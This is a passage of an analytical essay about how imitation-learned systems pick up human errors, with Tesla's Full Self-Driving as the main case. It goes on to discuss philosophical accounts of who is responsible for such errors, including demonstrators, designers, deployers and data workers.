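A designer who has the demonstrations and a robot that can safely fail a few dozen times can now be expected to find strategies that work for people but not for the robot. The designer can also be expected to find out when a policy relies on something irrelevant, such as a background colour, if they test it in situations where that cue points to the wrong action. Methods from 2025 can do both without anyone inspecting each demonstration, although CUPID's scores take about as much computing as training the policy.

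The same methods cannot reasonably be expected to reveal a failure that occurs once in many thousands of runs, or to identify the one demonstrator who caused it. The designer can still anticipate rare dangers, test for them in simulation, and check what a filter has removed before retraining.

Whether a tool can find errors that most demonstrators share depends on what the designer counts as success. At St George's, success meant agreeing with the selectors. If most selectors marked down applicants with foreign names, a tool like CUPID using that measure would have scored the fair decisions as harmful and marked them for removal. Collier's test, which compared two versions of one applicant, did not depend on the selectors' judgment, and any designer could have run it in 1979.

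## Human driving habits in self-driving software

Before Tesla released driving software that had learned from human drivers, it knew that most drivers roll through stop signs. In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive in a car running version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driver-assistance system. Version 11 had over 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Musk said version 12 had no line telling the car to stop at a stop sign, and it learned from videos of people driving Teslas, according to Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*.

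Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said during the drive that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to stop because regulators insisted. Even so, the car slowed but did not stop at one stop sign, and it drove over the painted marker.

### One full stop in 200

Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* describes the figure as the share of drivers who come to a complete halt at all stop signs. A driver who stops fully nine times out of ten would not count, so full stops could be much more common than one in 200. Neither account explains how Tesla measured the figure.

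Suppose one approach in 200 ends in a full stop. A policy that copies this rate exactly will stop fully once in 200 approaches at a sampling temperature of 1 and about once in 40,000 at 0.5.

The designer can instead give the full stops more weight. If each one counts $w$ times as much as a rolling stop, their share of the training data is

$$\frac{0.005\,w}{0.005\,w + 0.995}$$

To raise this share to 99%, $w$ has to be about 19,700. Discarding the rolling stops would be simpler, and a company with as much video as Tesla could do it, since a million approaches would still leave 5,000 full stops. But many of those drivers may have stopped only because another car was crossing. A policy trained on their stops could learn to stop for traffic and ignore the sign, much as a policy can learn to brake for a dashboard light. The designer would need examples of people stopping at empty junctions,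 perhaps from drivers hired to do so, or a reward for obeying the rules like the one Xiaomi used for DriveZero. Kothari does not report which method Tesla chose.

Musk also said that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving. But choosing good drivers would not have prevented rolling stops, because nearly all good drivers presumably make them too. Someone had to decide that a full stop was right, and by Musk's account regulators did.

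The rolling stops are the best evidence that FSD picked up a bad habit by imitation. Tesla had measured the habit in human drivers, trained the network on human driving, and found that it needed extra training to make the car stop. But the evidence is only the company's account of an unreleased version, and it doesn't show how often later versions roll through stop signs.

Two other cases are easy to confuse with this one. In 2022 Tesla recalled cars that could roll through stop signs, but its engineers had programmed that feature deliberately, so the recall is not evidence about imitation. In July 2025 a Tesla failed to stop at a stop sign in New Jersey and hit another car, killing its 82-year-old driver. Lambert (2026) found in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that Tesla had reported to the government that a driver-assistance system was engaged. But Tesla redacted parts of its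 report, and the public record does not show whether the system detected the sign. People who roll through stop signs usually slow down and look first, so a car that fails to give way may have a fault it did not learn from them.

### Permission to speed

Regulators made Tesla train its software not to copy a human habit at stop signs, but Tesla has asked European regulators to let the software speed when the drivers around it do.

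FSD does some things that European rules for driver assistance prohibit, so Tesla applied for exemptions. Its application, *Article 39*, describes a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", and presents respect for traffic rules as emerging from this learning. One of the five exemptions would let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic.

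Tesla supports this request with 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which FSD was already above the detected speed limit. In 98% of what it calls high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic, and in 99.9% of cases it was no faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

The study uses other drivers as the standard, so a car doing 60 km/h in a 50 zone passes if everyone else is doing 60. Because FSD was speeding in every sample, the study can't show how often it speeds or whether keeping to the limit would have been more dangerous. Swedish investigators were surprised to learn that the system routinely exceeds limits, according to newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026).

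A network that learned from people who speed would probably speed as well. But Tesla writes that the system will "adjust the maximum speed", which sounds more like a setting its engineers chose. The application doesn't show how much of the speeding comes from imitation and how much from such a setting. Either way, Tesla knows about the behaviour and wants to keep it.

### Tests in Brussels

In July 2026 johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD over three days and about 400 kilometres, as Schock (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD zu schnell in Tempo 30*. The group published its results in September in *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (johanna.be, 2026). FSD broke the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h sections tested in the Brussels region, averaging 44 km/h when it did. The group cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian hit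 at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. In 20 km/h residential zones, FSD exceeded the limit in 42% of cases.

Errors in the speed limit the car was using could explain much of this. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the car displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the 30 zones. It often recognised a 30 sign correctly and then displayed a limit of 50. A car travelling at 44 is within the limit if it is working from a limit of 50, so it is not copying drivers who disregard the law.

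But a wrong limit did not always lead to speeding. If both percentages cover the same stretches of road, the car displayed the wrong limit but still kept to 30 on at least 35% of them. Traffic may have held it back, since its average speed was higher where traffic flowed freely. It may also have learned from people to drive slowly on narrow streets. To separate these explanations, we would need to compare the car's speeds where it had the right limit, its speeds where it had the wrong one, and the speeds of local drivers. The car had the right limit in only about a tenth of the zones, so a 400-kilometre test could provide little such evidence.

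After 100 days with FSD in Australia, a researcher writing for the University of Queensland (2026) also reported trouble with signs and road layouts. The car had difficulty with speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those near schools, and it weaved from side to side almost every time it approached a small local bridge. The researcher observed that an experienced driver wouldn't make these kinds of errors. It is hard to see how the car could have learned to weave from people who drive straight across.

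The Brussels testers also took FSD onto cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists. The car repeatedly tried to overtake them, and Landymore reports that the supervising driver had to abort several attempts. The car did not display the correct speed limit on any of the six streets tested.

Overtaking a slow cyclist is legal on most other roads. If FSD learned to do it from people driving on ordinary streets, those people made no mistake, and the error was applying their behaviour where a different rule holds. A car that had never learned to recognise a cycle street would also overtake there. Demonstrations from cycle streets might help, but more demonstrations from ordinary streets would not. The testers also found FSD generally careful and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists, so the overtaking does not seem to come from general carelessness towards them.

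Belgian officials had reason to look for such problems. Before approving FSD in June 2026, they ran a 5,000-kilometre test, which EVwire says was designed to cover bicycle streets, supplementary signs and the detection of built-up areas. The system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, may come to an EU-wide vote on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make safety-related changes before EU-wide approval, Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

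### Red lights and wrong lanes

The errors that most worry American regulators look even less like copied habits. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, but no deaths.

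Most of the reports concern cars that drove through red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Six of the crashes happened after a car ran a red light at a junction. In at least some of these incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely, then set off while the light was still red. Several incidents took place at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

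Few drivers wait at a red light and then drive through it, so FSD is unlikely to have learned this from a common human habit. Some owners complained that the car failed to detect or display the light's true colour. The cluster in Joppa also suggests that something about the junction caused the software to make the error. Imitation could still contribute indirectly. A network might learn to set off when the cars beside it do, which usually works but fails when only the next lane has a green light. That error would come from the learning process, since the drivers in the recordings were watching their own light. NHTSA has not published a finding on the cause.

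By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash-order reports and four media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. In January Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand and expected to process about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). In March NHTSA gave Tesla until 17 April to finish its answers about the crashes. The investigation still appears to be at this preliminary stage, with no public sign of a recall or closure.

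### Fewer crashes, with a driver watching

A system that copies some of its demonstrators' bad habits may still be no more dangerous than they are, because it may make fewer slips. Tesla reports in its European application that Teslas using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It also reports that harsh acceleration was 83% to 95% less frequent. We would expect smoother driving if training had filtered out many of the drivers' random slips.

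But Tesla acknowledges that these comparisons don't account for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation within each type of road. People may switch FSD on when driving is easy and take over when it gets hard. The company therefore describes the results as associations, not estimates of FSD's effect.

The European figures are reassuring but limited. Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries, and the company attributes no collisions to the system. In the Netherlands, manually driven Teslas had 142 collisions in 311.6 million kilometres, according to figures tabulated by the blog Live in the Future. At that rate, and assuming the same definition of a collision, we would expect only about 0.6 collisions in 793,000 miles, so having none would not be surprising.

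The same table shows three collisions in 23.6 million kilometres with FSD, a rate about 3.5 times lower than for manual driving. However, 70% of the FSD distance was on highways, compared with 51% of the manual distance. All three collisions happened on other roads, where five would be expected at the manual rate. Even if FSD were no safer than manual driving on those roads, there would be three or fewer collisions about a quarter of the time. The evidence that FSD is safer is stronger on highways, where it had no collisions and 3.5 would be expected at the manual rate.

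Tesla's public claims have drawn harsher criticism. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* reports that claims that FSD was up to 10 times safer than human drivers relied on invalid comparisons. Two US senators repeated the criticism in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They objected that Tesla had compared crashes that set off its airbags with a broader category of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, and its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet. They also pointed out that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.

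The main results in the European application compare Teslas with Teslas, so they avoid the problem of comparing with the whole fleet. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which gave the first European approval, also relied on other evidence. It reports in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it compared European data from cars with and without FSD and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own.

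All the collision figures measure the software together with the person supervising it. If a driver stops the car from running a red light, the trip ends without a collision even though the software made a dangerous error. The figures may therefore be a fair guide to the safety of supervised driving but of little use for judging what the network learned.

### What a supervising driver can prevent

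Tesla and the regulators agree on the driver's formal role. Tesla classifies FSD as a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of automation, which means the driver must watch the road and intervene when necessary. Tesla adds that the level reflects how the manufacturer intends to divide responsibility, not what the technology can do. RDW says the driver "remains responsible and must always remain in control". NHTSA says the driver is fully responsible at all times, including for obeying traffic law.

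NHTSA is investigating whether drivers had enough warning and time to respond, and it has asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 50 km/h and would have to start braking about 32 metres before the line to stop gently. If it doesn't brake, the driver may need a second to be sure that something is wrong and another second to react, by which time the car is only 4 metres from the line. Stopping from that speed takes about 12 metres even with hard braking, so the car ends up 8 metres past the line. The driver could avoid this by always braking earlier, but that would remove much of the benefit of driver assistance.

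The driver has more time to deal with speeding, which can go on for minutes. But in Brussels the car usually displayed the wrong limit, so a driver who trusted the screen would have seen no reason to slow down. The driver could still have read the road signs and, according to the Belga News Agency, is legally responsible for the car under Belgium's approval, but Tesla supplied the misleading information.

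A driver supervising the software can see a rolling stop happening and has time to brake. But if very few people stop fully at stop signs, the supervisor probably doesn't either. Supervision works best against errors that would surprise the supervisor and leave time to react, so it is poor at catching habits the supervisor shares with the demonstrators.

Tesla also wants permission for the car to begin manoeuvres, such as lane changes, even while it is warning the driver to pay attention. In North America, the driver-monitoring system had issued a warning in the seven seconds before 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD. Tesla presents this small share as evidence that drivers are highly attentive, but it amounts to nearly 13 million lane changes.

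Tesla's robotaxis do not rely on a driver's supervision in this way. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that they exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate. The alleged speeding resembles both a common human habit and the trouble with time-restricted signs in Australia, and what Tesla should fix depends on the cause. But if the robotaxis do speed, Tesla can't blame a supervising driver for not slowing them down.

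## What it takes to be responsible for what a learned system does

The Dutch vehicle authority's statement that a Tesla's driver "remains responsible" could mean that the driver caused a crash, deserves blame for it, has to justify what they did, owes compensation, or has a duty to prevent the next one. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

An example from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, helps to separate different kinds of responsibility. A scientist is handling a glass tube of poison when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and many of her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would blame her for stumbling. She may still be answerable for using a fragile tube, because she chose it, and the families can ask her to justify that choice. If she can, she deserves no blame. Her employer might owe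 the families compensation even if nobody did anything wrong. Whoever runs the laboratory has a duty to make such accidents less likely, for example by buying stronger containers.

Confusing these kinds of responsibility can hinder safety. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes guidance that investigators in England's health service should not use the word "cause", because people associate it with blame. But investigators need to discuss causes to explain how a patient came to harm.

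A machine can cause harm too, but on the standard view, which Porter and colleagues share, it can't have moral duties or deserve blame. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a 1979 IBM slide with the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Many organisations now let computers make such decisions, so they need to know which people should answer for those decisions.

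### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that people can be blamed for what they did only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing and what could come of it. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the need for knowledge with John, who works at a fitness centre. John presses a button on the wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John pressed the button freely, but he didn't know what it did, and that would normally excuse him.

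Ignorance does not excuse someone who presses a button without knowing what it does if the ignorance is his own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. If it were an excuse, people could escape blame by taking care not to find things out.

It is harder to say what makes ignorance culpable. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that John is to blame for not reading the booklet only if he knew at the time that he ought to read it. If he didn't know, we have to ask whether that ignorance was his fault, and keep going back until we find an occasion when he knowingly did wrong. Such occasions are probably rare, so most people who do harm out of ignorance would deserve no blame. This view would excuse an engineer who skipped a safety test because it never occurred to them that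 they needed one.

Most philosophers reject that conclusion. William FitzPatrick holds that people are to blame for their ignorance if it results from faults such as arrogance or laziness and we could reasonably have expected them to avoid it. Neil Levy objects that we can't reasonably expect people to correct faults they don't see in themselves. Levy's objection has some force when the ignorance is about right and wrong, but much less when a profession has written down what its members must check. A driver who runs a red light can't plead ignorance of the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it.

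Philosophers also disagree about how precisely someone must foresee a harm. Some would blame John for Mary's broken arm only if he realised that she might break an arm, while others would blame him if he realised that someone might get hurt. Neither standard works well for learned systems. The strict one would excuse people for almost every surprise. Before 2025, for example, few people would have predicted that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it praise Nazis. Under the loose standard, almost nobody would be excused, because everyone knows that a learned system may go wrong somehow. It is more workable to hold people responsible for failures they could have foreseen in enough detail to test for or guard against.

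### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that some machines do harm for which nobody meets these conditions. The argument has six steps:

1. We can justly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict it.
2. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer passes control to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator answers for normal behaviour and the manufacturer for defects.
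3. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, and nobody can read off what a neural network has learned, so the manufacturer can't predict what it will do.
4. The operator often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast, has information that the operator lacks, or would cost too much to watch.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.
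6. We can't do without such machines, so society has to find a way of dealing with the gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. An executive misses an important meeting because the lift leaves them waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift has adjusted its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay.

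The third step applies to machines that keep learning while in use, but many systems trained on demonstrations stop changing when training ends, so their makers can test the same version that people will use. Tests give an estimate of how often a network fails, though they don't reveal everything it has learned. Matthias dismisses such statistics because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors, but we often blame people for harm that they could predict only statistically. Someone who releases a driving policy knowing that it fails to brake for one pedestrian in ten isn't excused by being unable to say which pedestrian it will hit.

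The sixth step is also doubtful. It may hold for another of Matthias's examples, a system that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no pathologist. But people can do without the robot dog he also imagines, an advanced version of Sony's AIBO that learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, came to a different conclusion about autonomous weapons. If such a weapon did something that would normally be a war crime, we might blame its designers, the commanding officer or the weapon itself. Sparrow rejects all three. Blaming the designers, for example, would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone we can justly hold responsible for the deaths, so it would be wrong to use these weapons.

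That requirement can be read in two ways. If it means that someone must be to blame for each wrongful death, it would also rule out ordinary shells, which sometimes malfunction through no one's fault. If it means only that someone must be answerable for the decision to use the weapon, the commander could meet it.

### Replies to the gap argument

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that people keep control through the decision to start a system. In the paper's example, a car factory runs by itself once someone presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots improvise a substitute that is not in the design. Nobody foresaw this, but it would not have happened without the button press. Calderonio argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon is open to blame for the same reason, and knows that the weapon may make mistakes.

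Nothing would have happened without the button, but that shows only that pressing it was a cause. A worker who starts the factory every morning on instructions is also a cause of what follows, and Calderonio accepts that holding this worker responsible for everything may go too far. The case for holding the commander responsible is stronger because of what the commander knows.

Another objection to blaming people for an earlier choice, as we do with drunk drivers, is that they often could not have known at the time where it would lead. Timpe (2011) discusses this objection, raised by Manuel Vargas, in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, and thinks that a better account of the knowledge condition makes it much less of a problem. But the objection is serious for learned systems, since people may decide to build a system years before anyone can tell what it will do.

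*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a better reply, based on risk. Someone with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't control the car during the seizure and didn't know it was coming, but did know that one might. Similarly, people who use a self-driving car know that it may hit a cyclist, even if they can't predict when. In both cases the person is at fault for taking the risk, so the later loss of control doesn't excuse them.

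This reply is stronger when a system is widely used. If a car has a serious crash on one trip in a million, a single owner will probably never see one. A company that runs five million trips should expect about five crashes and has a 99% chance of at least one, so it can't claim it didn't know such crashes would happen.

But knowingly taking a risk isn't enough to deserve blame. All drivers know they might injure a cyclist, but we don't blame careful drivers for accidents they couldn't avoid. We blame the driver with epilepsy if the risk was much higher than other road users should have to accept. So the reply depends on which risks are acceptable. A company whose cars crash once in a million trips may deserve praise if human drivers crash twice as often on the same roads. The chapter concedes that there may still be a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

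Others argue that people take on responsibility with a role. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), another Stanford Encyclopedia entry, describes Kirsten Martin's view that a company selling software for a particular kind of decision willingly takes on a duty to understand the ethics of that decision. It also recounts Donald Gotterbarn's example of a programmer who wrote software to move an X-ray device up and down a pole. The programmer didn't consider that a patient might be underneath, and the device crushed one. Gotterbarn concludes that programmers have a duty to think about how people will use their work.

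Roles are a good basis for assigning duties and deciding who must give an explanation, but a weaker basis for blame, because a system can cause harm even when people do everything their role requires. Porter and colleagues criticise a UNESCO recommendation for implying that liability always follows from a role. A chief executive who "takes responsibility" for an accident promises an explanation and perhaps amends, but that promise doesn't make them guilty.

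Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven want people to design systems so that responsibility gaps don't arise. They require a system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people involved. They also require at least one person to understand the system well enough to answer for it. A program that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background fails the first requirement. If their proposal is feasible, people can be at fault for leaving a gap open.

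Finally, we could accept the gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* denies that lack of control creates one, but argues that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Blame helps prevent wrongs from recurring, but if an algorithm ignores women's job applications, a programmer may be able to repair it without anyone being punished. Blame also affirms the victim's worth, but a funeral can do that too. The point about repair is good, although someone still needs to have the duty to make it. The point about funerals is less convincing, because a grieving family may also want to know why the death happened and whether anyone could have prevented it.

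### Many hands and harmless acts

When several people are at fault, it can be hard to work out how much each is to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, contributing to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a confusing display and weak investigation of earlier accidents. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the case, found it hard to blame any one person, because each failing might have been harmless without the others.

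Difficulty in dividing blame is different from a responsibility gap. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship had design flaws. Several people were to blame, even if nobody could say exactly how much blame each deserved.

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) considers a harder case, in which individually harmless actions add up to a harm. A partial example is the policy that steered into an obstacle because it averaged the routes of drivers who had all passed safely. Floridi proposes holding everyone whose actions helped cause such a harm fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, with exceptions where circumstances justify them.

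Two Dutch court cases illustrate the default and the exception. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that when a third joins, all three are entirely responsible, because any of them can easily fix the situation. The law also allowed up to three boats to moor side by side on a certain river. In 1931 the court ruled that when a fourth joined them, only the fourth was responsible, because the others could not easily do anything about it.

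Floridi admits that this kind of responsibility can be unfair. One answer is that some unfairness is tragic and unavoidable. Another is that people who know the rule in advance can take more care and put pressure on one another. The proposal is meant to prevent harm, not to punish, so it makes more sense as a way of assigning duties than as an account of blame. It also works only if people know they are part of the group. A cyclist can see the other two, but someone whose driving a company recorded years ago may not know that the resulting software exists.

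### Blame for the nearest person

In practice, blame often falls on whoever was operating the system. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people behind it. Porter and colleagues explain that this is often unfair because the operator had too little control or knowledge. It can also be unfair to an operator who was at fault, if other people were too.

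In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver was negligent, and a court sentenced the driver for endangerment. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable. Only the driver was held liable, although the company's weak safety culture and inadequate precautions in the car had contributed to the death.

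Porter and colleagues argue that a duty is fair only if the person can realistically carry it out. For example, they consider it unfeasible to expect someone to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds. A driver whose car fails to brake for a red light may have only about two seconds. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* nevertheless calls the user, such as the occupant of a self-driving car, the most obvious culprit. The user may be the easiest to identify, but may also know much less about the risk than others do.

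### How people assign blame

Psychologists have studied whom people blame when a machine does harm. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments about bail, with 200 and 194 American participants after attention checks. Each participant read about eight defendants drawn from real cases in Broward County, Florida. In the first experiment, a judge followed advice from either an AI program or another judge. In the second, either the program or a human judge made the decision. Participants also learned whether each defendant had gone on to commit a new crime.

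They then rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The statements covered eight kinds of responsibility, including having a task, having the necessary skills, causing the outcome, deserving blame or praise, and owing compensation.

Participants saw people as more responsible than programs for doing the job. People scored more than 0.2 points higher on each of the four statements about tasks, authority, skills and obligations. Ratings did not differ significantly for causing the outcome, deserving blame or owing compensation. For people and programs alike, the statement that they should justify their decisions received the strongest agreement.

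The result for blame is easy to overstate. Blame and compensation got the lowest ratings for both humans and programs, so participants may have been equally reluctant to blame either. They rated only the adviser or decision-maker, not the judge who followed the advice, the court that adopted the program or the company that made it, so the study doesn't show how people would divide blame among them. The participants were also younger and much more liberal than Americans in general.

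Other experiments suggest that how much people blame robots compared with humans depends on the situation. Lima and colleagues cite a study by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people blamed robots more than humans for failing to choose the action with the best overall outcome. In another, by Furlough and colleagues, people blamed robots and humans about equally when the robot was autonomous and the main cause of the harm.

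These findings help predict whom the public will blame, and they suggest that people want explanations from automated systems. But they can't settle who deserves blame, because a majority of respondents can share an error just as a majority of demonstrators can. Lima and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people who can't find an intentional culprit tend to read intentions into others, which could lead them to blame someone even when nobody is at fault. The participants in the bail study didn't know who had tested the program, what the tests had found, or who could have stopped the court from using it, so they couldn't judge whether anyone behind the program met the conditions of control and knowledge.

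## Which errors data sources, designers and deployers could have prevented

Demonstrators control what they do while being recorded, designers control what a system learns from the recordings, and deployers control where the system is used and who monitors it. They also know different things. For example, a surgeon may know why they placed a clip in a particular spot during a recorded operation, but only the company that trained a robot on the recording knows how the robot chooses between two spots.

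### The argument from the first mistake

Whoever sets a policy's sampling temperature affects how often it repeats its demonstrators' mistakes. If 10 of 100 recorded drivers fail to brake for a pedestrian, a policy that copies them fails as often as they did at a temperature of 1, and almost never near zero. The drivers' behavior is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Blaming the demonstrators because they made the mistake first and the machine only copied it therefore ignores the effect of the temperature setting.

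If 60 of the 100 drivers fail to brake, the low-temperature policy never brakes. At least 11 of those 60 would have had to brake for it to learn the right action, so no single driver could have prevented the harm by being more careful. The designer could have prevented it single-handedly by comparing the records with what drivers ought to do. In Floridi's example of the moored boats, the Dutch court similarly excused the first three because they could not easily put things right.

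Joint responsibility is plausible for a group that can act together. If most surgeons share a dangerous habit, for example, their professional association can investigate it and change how surgeons train. The 60 drivers could have changed the result together, but holding them jointly responsible is much less plausible because they have never met and don't know that anyone is training software on their records.

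When the learner introduces the error, it can't be traced to a demonstrator's mistake. The drivers who passed an obstacle safely, some on the left and others on the right, did nothing wrong, and neither did the careful driver whose imitator drifted off the road.

Drivers who fail to brake are still answerable to the pedestrian in front of them. Whether they are also responsible for what software trained on their driving does years later depends on what they knew and could control when they were recorded.

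### People recorded at work

Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, India, for $90 a month. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reports that she was wearing a camera at work for the third time, and that she learned only from the reporter that the footage would train robots. If one of those robots hurts somebody, she meets neither condition for blame, because she didn't know what the recording was for and had little choice about making it.

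Others know that they are training robots but probably don't know which ones. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, which pays gig workers to film themselves preparing food, stocking shelves and repairing equipment. The company says it collected over a million hours of video in the first month of a trial, and it declines to name its customers. People who film themselves making coffee can foresee that a robot may copy them, but they can hardly foresee that it will serve hot drinks to confused patients on a ward. They owe the company little more than an honest recording of how they make coffee.

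Surgeons understand the dangers of surgery, but those whose videos are reused to train robots made the videos for another purpose. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained surgical robots partly on videos from public datasets and online sources. The videos lack data on how the instruments moved, so the researchers estimated the movements from the images, with average errors of 6.3 millimetres for one instrument and 9.5 for another. When an estimate is wrong, the robot can learn a movement that the surgeon never made. Adding the videos still made the robots considerably better on real tissue, so the designers had a good reason to accept imprecise estimates. The designers made that decision, and the surgeons in the videos had no part in it.

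A surgeon's duty is to treat the patient, not to set a good example for a robot, and an improvised response to an emergency can save the patient but be dangerous to copy. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* recommends informing surgeons when their data train new models, which would at least give them a chance to warn the designer. The interview study *Barriers to the adoption of routine surgical video recording* found that 12 of 13 participants thought hospitals should own such videos, and none opposed using them to develop algorithms. A hospital that owns and licenses the videos becomes the data source, and should tell the buyer what is missing from them.

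### Instructions, time limits and equipment

Paid demonstrators and annotators (people who label or grade examples) usually know they are helping to build or test a system. That strengthens the case for holding them responsible for errors, but they often have little control over how they do the work.

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) studied 210 instruction documents for data workers and drew on interviews with 55 workers, managers and clients, focusing on outsourced work in Venezuela and Argentina. It found that the instructions impose the client's way of interpreting the data, and that poverty and dependence leave workers with no real option but to obey. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) explains that small groups of researchers and AI practitioners write most such instructions, which people tend to accept as "indisputable". If an instruction is wrong, the more faithfully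 workers follow it, the more systematic the error becomes, and hiring more workers doesn't help.

Google's instructions to people who graded answers from Bard, an early chatbot, let them in some cases rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, without "a rigorous fact check", according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. One training example concerned doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A grader who approved a wrong dose after a quick search would have followed the instructions. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports Google's statement that such ratings measure how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a wrong rating would not teach the model an error, but it could still hide one from the people responsible for fixing it.

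Time limits also affect accuracy. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Of these, 69% had to meet estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of that group said the times were often too short for accurate work. Nearly half of all respondents got tasks they weren't properly trained for at least several times a week. One described having five paid minutes to review a video that could last three hours. A union helped run the survey and found respondents through social media and workers' networks, so it may over-represent people with complaints, but five minutes is too short to check a three-hour video regardless of how the worker feels about the job.

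Workers do have some control. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because the time was too short, and someone who could have skipped a question about drug doses but guessed instead bears some responsibility for the answer. But employers can discourage skipping. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024, AWU-CWA and TechEquity report, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

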